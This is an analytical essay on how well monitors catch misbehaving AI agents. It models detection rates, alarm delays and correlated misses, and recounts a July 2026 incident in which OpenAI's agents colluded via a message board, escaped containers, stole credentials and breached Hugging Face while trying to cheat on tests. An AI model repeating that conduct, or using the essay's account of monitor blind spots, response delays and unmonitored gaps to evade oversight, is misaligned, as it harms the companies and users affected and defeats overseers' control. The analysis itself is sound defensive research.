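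Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that the probes work well on data they were not trained on. Even a probe with a modest detection rate would be useful if it caught cases those monitors missed.

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three common benchmarks. Its examples include copying solutions from memory despite instructions not to, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising an evaluation. METR put awareness of an evaluation in a separate category from reward hacking, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. When half of all runs contain the behaviour, a monitor with METR's 87% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate is correct in about 95% of its alarms. Scheming is presumably far rarer, so there would be few natural examples for training or testing a probe to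 detect it.

### Monitoring inside OpenAI

OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents works at a much stricter setting. In March 2026 the company said that GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, was reviewing 99.9% of the agents' traffic, including their reasoning. The rest came mostly from custom or local set-ups. According to IT Brief UK, no alert from the five months of monitoring mentioned earlier reached the highest severity.

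The false-positive rate can be no higher than the alert rate, since false alarms cannot outnumber alarms. If there were only 10 million trajectories, rather than tens of millions, and all of the roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts were false, the monitor would still have wrongly raised such an alert on only one trajectory in 10,000, the rate the previous section found acceptable. The alert count does not show the detection rate, because the absence of top-severity alerts could mean either that no agent did anything so serious or that the monitor missed it.

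OpenAI has published some evidence about how often its monitor misses misbehavior. The monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. The result would also be weak if there were few employee reports. For example, catching all of 20 reported cases would still be consistent with a detection rate as low as 86%, and only for the kind of case that employees notice.

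In July 2026 OpenAI described another test, which it had run after pausing a long-running model that kept working around restrictions. It replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, an agent explored other machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees, which another reader might rate as more serious. A replayed agent also does not always misbehave again, so the number of original incidents can't be used as the number of misbehaviours the monitor could have caught.

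By October 2026 OpenAI had the system outlined earlier, with four automated layers and a human response. The company lists three ways of evaluating it: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat it.

Each layer of such a cascade can miss some attempts, so the detection rate depends on where in the cascade it is measured. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer.

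### From 5% to an affordable rate

The table sets the published rates side by side.

| Source | Misbehaviour | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Reward hacking, natural | 5% | 87% |
| METR | Sandbagging, mostly staged | 5% | 78% |
| Hall and Thompson | Reward hacking, natural | 5% | Nearly all |
| Hall and Thompson | Sandbagging, mostly staged | 5% | About 80% |
| Storf and colleagues | Completed secret tasks | Average over 0–20% | 85% and 87% |
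| OpenAI's internal monitor, March 2026 | Moderate-severity alerts | At most about 0.01% | Unknown |

The argument about repeated attempts depends on the detection rate at a false-positive rate near that in the last row, but the tests in the other rows used much higher false-positive rates. As a rough extrapolation, if the suspicion scores of innocent and misbehaving runs both follow bell curves of the same width, a monitor that catches 87% of misbehaving runs at a 5% false-positive rate would catch about 17% at 0.01%, and one that catches 78% would catch about 10%. If misses were also independent, the chance of at least one flag would reach 90% after 13 attempts with the first monitor and 23 with the second. At a 5% false-positive rate, two attempts would be enough with either monitor.

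Real scores do not follow bell curves, so these figures are only an illustration. METR found that its monitors seldom gave a score between 0 and 10. If a monitor gives the top score of 10 to 2% of innocent runs, its overseers cannot bring the false-positive rate below 2% by raising the threshold. They would need a finer scale, an average over several readings or a second stage. Storf and colleagues found that a scale from 1 to 10 worked significantly better at low false-positive rates than a yes or no, but ten possible scores still allow very few thresholds.

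The test sets are also too small to directly measure a false-positive rate low enough for practical use. METR measured false-positive rates on 1,014 innocent runs that people had checked. Even if a monitor flagged none of them, its true rate could be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it flagged none of the 3,750 innocent trajectories in the test set of Storf and colleagues, the limit would be 0.08%. To show that a rate is below 0.01%, testers need about 30,000 innocent runs without a false alarm.

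MALT contains another 8,229 runs that METR presumes innocent, but nobody has checked them by hand, and METR expects about 6% of their labels to be wrong. If those errors are unnoticed misbehaviour, a perfect monitor would flag about 490 of these runs and appear to have a false-positive rate of 6%. Testers who want to measure very low rates therefore need labels that are more accurate than the monitor, which requires a lot of human reading.

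### Estimating what the monitor missed

Overseers can review the alarms raised in real traffic to find out what share are correct. Misses are much harder to count because missed attempts are unlabelled and look like any other unflagged trajectory.

Reading a random sample of the trajectories a monitor left unflagged can reveal missed attempts if the behaviour is common, but fails if it is rare. In the previous section's example, ten of 10 million trajectories contained an attempt, and the monitor flagged six and missed four. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged trajectories would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of including one of those four. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read more than half of all the traffic. An audit of 1,000 that found nothing would be compatible with as many as 30,000 missed attempts.

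Reviewers can improve their odds of finding missed attempts by sampling more heavily just below the alarm threshold. To correct for the uneven sampling, they count each case as 100 if it came from a group in which they read one trajectory in 100. This sampling helps if most missed attempts scored just below the threshold, but it doesn't help find an attempt that the monitor scored at 0, as o4-mini did with the agent that slowed the clock.

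Overseers could also have another AI system audit the unflagged material, but this can be expensive. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage to investigate the July breach of Hugging Face, which had left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. METR warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable and that one model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An auditor with the same blind spots as the monitor will miss the same misbehavior and wrongly report that the material is clean.

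Hall and Thompson are more hopeful about estimating how common a behaviour is, which does not require catching every case. If a monitor flags a share *q* of all trajectories, and its detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f* are known, the base rate is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If a monitor with *d* = 87% and *f* = 5% flags 13.2% of trajectories, the implied base rate is 10%. But if only one trajectory in a million contains an attempt, the monitor flags 5.00008% of them instead of 5%, and nobody knows a false-positive rate precisely enough to detect that difference. The method can therefore estimate how common reward hacking is at the frequencies Goodfire found, but not how common scheming is if it is rare.

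Because real attacks are rare, overseers can test a monitor by placing transcripts of known attacks in the stream it reads and counting how many it flags. They need few transcripts to estimate the detection rate. If the monitor flags 80 of 100, its detection rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The same transcripts can also test the rest of the process, including human review. GovAI recommends that companies report what fraction of synthetic attacks reaches human review, and what fraction of those the reviewers then escalate.

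Seeded attacks test a monitor only on attacks its testers thought of, and GovAI stresses that the figures are informative only if synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Nobody has a collection of real scheming attempts for comparison. Recorded incidents are more realistic, but they probably overrepresent cases that are easy to detect, because we know only about the ones that someone or something noticed.

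Testers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. An agent that leaves a security hole in a program may have done so deliberately or by mistake, and the code can be identical in both cases. Storf and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the harmful goal themselves and checking the outcome with a program. In real traffic no one has assigned the goal, so reviewers are less certain that an unflagged transcript was a miss when the agent's intent is hard to read.

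Overseers need to know more than the detection rate, even if it is measured perfectly. Seeded attacks mainly test one of the claims that monika_j and Hobbhahn distinguish, that monitors detect a rogue agent where the monitors are running. Overseers also need to know how much is monitored, and GovAI asks companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. An overall figure such as 99.9% can hide a gap, because the unmonitored 0.1% may be concentrated in a few unusual set-ups where an agent could work unobserved for a long time.

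GovAI also wants companies to report the time between an attack and its detection. Its recommendations concern offline monitoring, in which the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. Every rate above counts a seeded attack as detected even if it reaches a reviewer three days later, by which time a real agent could have finished its attack.

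## Whether the catch comes before the success

Each attempt is another chance for the agent to succeed, as well as for the monitor to catch it. The formula for the chance of at least one flag in *n* attempts leaves out the agent's chance of success, so it counts a flag even if the harm is already done.

### A race between two probabilities

Suppose the monitor catches and blocks each attempt with probability *d*, and an attempt that it misses succeeds with probability *s*. The agent keeps trying until the monitor catches it or an attempt succeeds. If every attempt is a fresh draw, each one can end in three ways:

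- The monitor catches it, with probability *d*.
- It succeeds, with probability (1 − *d*)*s*.
- Neither happens, with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*), and the agent tries again.

Let *P* be the chance that the catch comes first. If neither happens, the agent is back where it started and the chance is *P* again. Therefore

*P* = *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)*P*,

and solving for *P* gives

*P* = *d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*s*).

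The catch comes first 92% of the time when *d* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.01, but only 9% of the time when the two values are swapped. The campaign lasts about nine attempts on average in both cases, so the number of attempts doesn't indicate whether the catch or the success came first.

The chance that the catch comes before the success depends mainly on the ratio of *d* to *s*. The odds of a catch are *d* to (1 − *d*)*s*, which is close to *d* to *s* when *d* is small. If both probabilities in the first case were ten times lower, the average campaign would last 91 attempts instead of nine, but the chance of a catch would fall only from 92% to 91%.

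In the second case, twenty attempts give an 18% chance of at least one flag, but only an 8% chance of a flag before the first success. With more attempts, the chance of at least one flag would eventually get close to 100%, but the chance of a flag before the first success can never rise above 9%.

A more capable agent can lower the chance of a catch by succeeding more often and raising fewer flags. If a new model is five times as likely to succeed as the agent in the first case and half as likely to raise a flag, the chance of a catch falls from 92% to 51%.

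A tighter alarm budget also lowers the chance of a catch in time. By the rough extrapolation above, a monitor that catches 87% of misbehaving runs at a 5% false-positive rate might catch 17% at 0.01%. Against an agent with *s* = 0.1, the stricter threshold would cut the chance of a catch in time from about 99% to 67%. But *s* may be much higher than 0.1. Storf and colleagues gave agents secret tasks, and the agents completed about half of them. With *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.17, the chance of a catch in time is 29%. Those agents were following instructions in a test environment, so their success rate is not an estimate for real scheming, but it does suggest that simple harmful tasks can succeed quickly.

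When attempts are hard to count, the chance that a catch comes before a success can be calculated from how often each happens over time. If catches and successes each occur at random at a constant rate, this chance is the catch rate divided by the sum of the two rates. *A Model-Based Approach to Anomaly Detection* (Gonçalves, Menasché and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula to estimate how often a detector's next false alarm will come before the next real anomaly.

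### Campaigns that need several successes

Some goals take several steps, such as getting out of a sandbox, finding a password and then copying data. Suppose the agent needs *k* successes, keeps each one it achieves, and loses everything if the monitor catches it at any point. It then has to win the race *k* times in a row, which happens with probability

((1 − *d*)*s* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*s*))ᵏ.

In the second case, the agent completes a single step before being caught 91% of the time, but completes five only 62% of the time. The chance of a catch therefore rises from 9% for one step to about 38% for five, passes one-half at eight and reaches 90% at 24. Long campaigns favour the defender because they require more successes, and failed attempts don't change the odds.

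The steps are rarely equally hard. If four of the five steps have *d* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.1, and the fifth has *d* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.01, the chance of a catch is 94%. The fifth step, which is both difficult and closely watched, raises that chance more than a dozen steps like the other four would.

At the other extreme, a single action can complete the task. An agent with access to a mailbox can forward confidential messages to an outsider in one email, which will almost certainly arrive. When *s* is close to 1, the formula gives *P* ≈ *d*, so a monitor that flags a tenth of such emails prevents about a tenth of the leaks, provided it blocks the flagged emails before they are sent.

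Developers can sometimes turn a one-step task into a longer one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's new network controls are meant to ensure that breaking into one workload or service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. In the model, this raises *k*. The benefit is smaller if agents can share what they gain, because a password that one agent finds saves the others a step.

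### Alarms that take time to stop the agent

So far, a catch has also blocked the attempt. Many monitors only raise an alarm, and the agent carries on until someone shuts it down. Suppose the shutdown takes effect after *L* further attempts. To prevent the harm, three things have to happen:

1. Every attempt before the flag fails without raising one.
2. The flagged attempt also fails, because nothing blocked it.
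3. The next *L* attempts all fail.

The chance of this is

*d*(1 − *s*) / (1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)) × (1 − *s*)ᴸ.

The table gives the result for *s* = 0.01, with the monitor from the first case and with a perfect monitor that flags every attempt.

| Further attempts before shutdown (*L*) | Stopped in time, *d* = 0.1 | Stopped in time, *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 50 | 55% | 60% |
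| 100 | 33% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

At a delay of *L* = 50 attempts, replacing the mediocre monitor with a perfect one raises the chance of a catch in time from 55% to 60%. Keeping the mediocre monitor but shutting the agent down after ten further attempts raises it to 82%. When the delay is long, money would be better spent on faster response than on a better monitor.

False alarms also lengthen the delay. At the earlier rate of 12 alerts an hour, a single reviewer would take almost 42 hours to reach a real alarm queued behind 500 false ones. The agent could therefore succeed before anyone reviews the alarm, even if the monitor flagged its first attempt.

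The delay *L* is counted in attempts, so each hour adds more to it when the agent works faster or when many copies work at once. For an agent that makes ten attempts an hour, a five-hour response time gives *L* = 50, which rises to 5,000 if a hundred such copies are pursuing the same goal.

The surest way to catch a dangerous action in time is to have a monitor review it before it runs. OpenAI offers such a monitor with its coding agent, for actions that need elevated permissions. The monitor can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary tests on recordings from the July 2026 incident, OpenAI found that the monitor would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But harmless actions also have to wait for review, and each false alarm interrupts someone's work.

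### How long intruders go unnoticed

Computer security has a long record of slow detection. Mandiant, a security firm that is now part of Google Cloud, publishes the median dwell time each year, which is the number of days between an intrusion and its discovery. It was 416 days in 2011 and 24 days in the year to September 2020, according to a Mandiant announcement reposted by Cybertzar. *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* (Bruneau, 2016) gives 146 days for 2015, and Google Cloud gives 16 days for 2022 and 10 for 2023.

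*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median has since risen, to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Espionage cases and cases of North Korean IT workers hired under false identities account for much of the latest rise. Both groups had a median of 122 days. The IT workers are perhaps the closest human parallel to a scheming agent, because their employer gave them their access and most of what they do is ordinary work.

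A median dwell time of 14 days is much better than 416, but it may still be too long. Mandiant's own red teams, which attack clients' networks with permission, needed only five to seven days on average to reach their objectives when the median dwell time was 10 days. If detection occurs at a constant rate, a median of 10 days means an average of about 14. With an average of six days to success, the formula for random arrivals gives the defender a 29% chance of detecting the intruder first. This is a rough estimate, because neither rate is really constant and red teams may be more skilled than the average intruder.

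Dwell time also makes defenders look better than they are in some respects. It counts an intrusion as detected even when the intruder announces it. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), attackers informed the victim in 14% of the 2025 cases and in 44% of the ransomware cases, where a ransom demand usually means the attack has already worked. A rise in ransomware can therefore shorten dwell times without any improvement in detection. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody ever found. On the other hand, Mandiant investigates breaches serious enough to need outside help, so the figures probably also leave out many intrusions that defenders stopped within minutes.

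Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2025 organisations took about nine days to discover an intruder themselves, and 25 days when an outsider alerted them. Intrusions lasted far longer, 393 days on average, when attackers used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor they install on network devices that cannot run ordinary security software. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder they can no longer find out how it got in.

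Attackers have become faster. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group that does the damage. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Security teams therefore have less time to deal with what looks like a minor infection, although the second group does not always start at once. In one case it became active after about 70 minutes. Mandiant advises treating minor alerts as urgent, which is sensible but difficult given the number of false alarms that security teams already face.

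### The July 2026 incident as a timeline

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented race of this kind involving AI. The table follows OpenAI's two accounts and, for detection at Hugging Face, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another messages on an internal server for software packages, and reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May |
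| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | An alert led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | After another alert, responders found the compromise, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Regained internet access, set up a new message board and shared 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning were not running on these evaluations |
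| 11 July | Extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and ran commands on one at 16:07 | Hugging Face's security tools produced signals, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time |
| 12–13 July | Gained administrator-level access to several clusters and copied private data | Hugging Face cut off the intruder's network access. The last action was at 14:14 on 13 July |
| 19 July | Took over further OpenAI systems | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37 |
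| 20–25 July | | OpenAI connected its alert to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and stopped all use of the main model by 25 July |

OpenAI had two alerts before the breach, the first two weeks ahead. This would count as a catch under the formula for at least one flag. But the first alert stopped nothing, and the second led to repairs that the agents got around within about a day of the restart. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had noticed it weeks earlier.

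Agents did much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems after the alarm. The response on 19 July took five hours and 34 minutes, and in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, broke out of a container onto its host machine and created a new administrator account.

Hugging Face was fast by the standards of network security. About 58 hours passed between the first theft of secrets and the intruder's last action, compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days. But the agents were faster, taking less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

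The catch still limited the damage. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests they were trying to cheat on, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Whether the defenders caught the agents in time depends on what counts as success. The agents succeeded on 11 July if success means gaining access to another company's servers, but they never got a better test score, because OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check they were trying to defeat. Overseers should define *s* by the harm they want to prevent, since an agent can do a great deal of harm without reaching its goal.

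Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, which give a rough measure of how much an agent can do before an alarm. They include 1,135 on 10 July, or about 47 an hour, and 7,677 on 11 July, or about 320 an hour. Most were routine steps, so these rates are not values of *L*. But an hour's delay allowed almost seven times as much activity on the second day, so an alarm is most useful while the agent is still looking for a way in.

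### Would the later monitor have been in time?

The breach began at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI says its later monitor would have paged staff more than a day earlier. At that point the agents were still looking for a way in. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the page had come as early as OpenAI says and both steps had gone to plan, the agents would have been stopped many hours before the breach.

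When OpenAI reviewed its old training and evaluation records, it used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system benefited from the same work, its success on this incident is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one. The claim also covers only whether the system would page staff, not whether they would then stop the evaluation. In June a security tool alerted staff, who investigated and let the evaluation continue. Cybersecurity tests are supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so it was easy to mistake a real attack for part of the test.

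The 30-minute rule addresses that mistake because the activity now stops unless someone can show that it is harmless. This should help more than a modest gain in *d* would. But if severe alerts are often false, staff will have to pause many harmless experiments and may start clearing alarms too readily. OpenAI is also working on tools to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

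### What one catch puts an end to

The model treats a catch as the end of the campaign. In practice it may end only one attempt, one running copy or one method. Suppose that only a share *r* of catches ends the campaign, while the rest block a single attempt and leave the agent free to try again. The chance that the campaign ends before a success is then

*dr* / (*dr* + (1 − *d*)*s*).

With *d* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.01, the chance that a decisive catch comes before a success is 92% if every catch is decisive, but 53% if only one in ten is. A company that blocks an action, resets the agent and carries on loses most of the benefit of its monitor.

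Copies cause a similar problem. If ten copies of an agent each run the 92% race separately, and overseers shut down only the copy they catch, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. If the first catch stops all ten, that chance falls back to 8%. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that in July about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but the board allowed each to continue from where others had stopped, so shutting down any one of them would have made little difference.

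An agent's changes to a system can also remain after the agent has stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the earlier work. Kutscher notes the same problem in network defence, where backdoors on devices routinely survive the standard clean-up. After a catch, responders need to find everything the agent changed or stored, which takes much longer than switching it off.

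There is a good argument that a confirmed catch should count for more with AI than with human intruders. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so what one copy does is evidence about all of them. A company can withdraw the model everywhere, whereas catching one burglar does not stop the others. OpenAI eventually withdrew the main model and others derived from it, ending both their training and their use, and put the weights in restricted storage. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some other training also stopped for a fortnight. OpenAI could also use the recordings to look for the same behaviour elsewhere.

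Even so, withdrawal was slow and incomplete at first. On 23 July staff reported that all workloads using that family of models had been shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A new model may also learn the same behaviour if its training rewards it. OpenAI found that probing of its infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs that produced the main model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded this probing. The company is now changing how it trains and tests later models.

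A catch at one company does even less to address misbehaving models elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with enough access to run the models and examine their training data.

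## When misses are correlated

The formulas for the chance of a catch in time assume that each attempt is detected independently, at the same rate *d*. But a measured detection rate is usually an average over many kinds of attempt. If an agent keeps repeating one kind, its chance of being caught on each attempt depends on the rate for that kind, which may be far from the average.

### Why the average rate is too optimistic

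Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt for half of all kinds of attempt, and never catches the other half. Its average detection rate is 10%. If it caught every kind at that rate, it would flag at least one of twenty attempts 88% of the time. But if the agent picks one kind at random and repeats it twenty times, there is a 50% chance that the monitor never catches that kind, so all twenty attempts escape. Otherwise, they all escape with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The chance of at least one flag is therefore 49%, and further repetition can never raise it above 50%.

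The error always goes in this direction. The chance that *n* attempts of one kind all escape, (1 − *d*)ⁿ, is a convex function of *d*, which means that its graph curves upwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. With E for the average over kinds,

E[(1 − *d*)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − E[*d*])ⁿ.

For two or more attempts, the two sides are equal only if every kind has the same detection rate. With two attempts, the difference is exactly the variance of *d* across kinds. For the half-blind monitor the variance is 0.01, so both attempts escape detection with probability 0.82 instead of 0.81. A test that repeats each kind only once or twice could easily miss such a small difference.

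Correlated misses also make it less likely that the monitor catches an agent before it succeeds. If each undetected attempt has a 1% chance of success, the half-blind monitor catches the agent first in 48% of campaigns, compared with 92% for a monitor with a uniform 10% chance of detecting each attempt. The difference arises because an agent that starts with an undetectable kind of attempt can continue until it succeeds.

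### A continuous spread of detection rates

Real detection rates are unlikely to fall into two neat groups. Statisticians often model a spread of probabilities with the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, the mean is again 10%, but about half of all kinds have a detection rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 8% have one above 50%. The number of flags in a campaign that repeats one kind then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the chance that all *n* attempts escape is

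(1 − 0.1/1) × (1 − 0.1/2) × (1 − 0.1/3) × … × (1 − 0.1/*n*).

Each factor is the chance that an attempt escapes, given that all the earlier ones did. The monitor flags the first attempt with probability 10%. If it misses that one, it flags the second with probability 5%, and after 19 misses it flags the twentieth with probability 0.5%. The monitor doesn't change, but a run of misses is evidence that the agent is using a kind of attempt the monitor rarely catches.

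| Attempts of one kind | Uniform 10% rate | Half-blind monitor | Beta(0.1, 0.9) rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 21% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 31% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 41% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 53% |

The chance of escape falls exponentially with the number of attempts, *n*, at a uniform rate, but only as a power of *n*, roughly 0.94 × *n*^(−0.1), with these beta rates. Halving that chance would then take about a thousand times as many attempts. The chance of a flag reaches 90% after 22 attempts at the uniform rate, but only after about five billion with the beta rates.

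Nobody has measured how detection rates vary across kinds of scheming, so the beta parameters are illustrative. But the exponent is always *a*, which is small when many kinds have detection rates near zero. Overseers facing long campaigns therefore gain more by improving detection of the kinds their monitor almost never catches than by raising its average detection rate.

### Programs that fail together

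Reliability engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and a voting system runs them all and takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, a few fairly reliable programs would make an extremely reliable system.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why programs written by separate teams may not fail independently. For each input, let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over inputs, this probability is the square of the mean failure rate plus the variance of θ, the same result as for two attempts of one kind. Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought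 unlikely in most applications. In one invented example, no programmer's program failed on about 99% of inputs, and at most 10% of programmers' programs failed on any of the rest. Voting among five versions cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas the independence formula predicted a factor of more than 100,000.

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson (1986), *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independence implies,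 and eight failed together on two of those cases. Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited precision.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students blamed the result on a casual development process. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and reported very few identical faults in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had counted faults in the code instead of failures on the same input, and had not tested for independence. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs developed by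 a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence. In their experiment, combining versions in groups of three still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, and they did not conclude that redundancy is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs by different companies' agents also shared failures. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the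 specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The other programs averaged about 173 failures each on their own.

### Adding a second monitor

A second monitor helps most if it catches what the first one misses, and overseers can't tell whether it does from its detection rate alone. Suppose they add a second monitor to the half-blind one and act on a flag from either. The table compares two candidates, both with an average detection rate of 10%. Their flags are independent within each kind of attempt.

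| Second monitor | Chance of a flag, one attempt | Chance of a flag, twenty of one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Blind to the same kinds | 18% | 50% |
| Blind to the opposite kinds | 20% | 99% |

The two candidates look almost identical in a test of single attempts, but over a campaign one barely reduces the chance of escape while the other cuts it almost to zero. Either one also adds false alarms, which count against the same alarm budget.

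The chance that two monitors both miss an attempt is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across kinds of attempt. If each monitor is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence would predict. Overseers probably need monitors that work in different ways to achieve this, such as one that reads text and one that reads activations. As Ron and colleagues recount, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory in 1989 and argued that different development methods may make multi-version systems more reliable.

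Improving both monitors on the same test cases could undo some of this benefit. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Knight and Leveson gave every program a different set of acceptance tests so that a common test would not filter out common faults.

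Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failing program versions make similar errors, since otherwise their outputs differ. Monitors lack this protection, because two monitors that miss an attempt for different reasons still give the same output, no flag.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many monitors are language models, and several studies have measured how strongly such models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that the correlation is stronger between more accurate models and between models with shared characteristics. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human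 forecasters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into an effective number of judges. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the effective number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By this formula, they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

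Pairing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared pairs of 15 open models that judged the same claims. With one way of reading the models' activations, choosing a pair from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading them it did not fall at all. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two error rates, the chance that both err is

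*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If two monitors each miss 13% of attempts, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 1.7% when their misses are independent, 4.6% when the correlation is 0.26 and 5.8% when it is 0.36. A second monitor is therefore still worth having for single attempts, but assuming independence understates the pair's miss rate by a factor of about three at these correlations.

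How overseers combine monitors also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Overseers who act on any monitor's flag, instead of waiting for a majority, can benefit when only one monitor is right, though they also get every monitor's false alarms.

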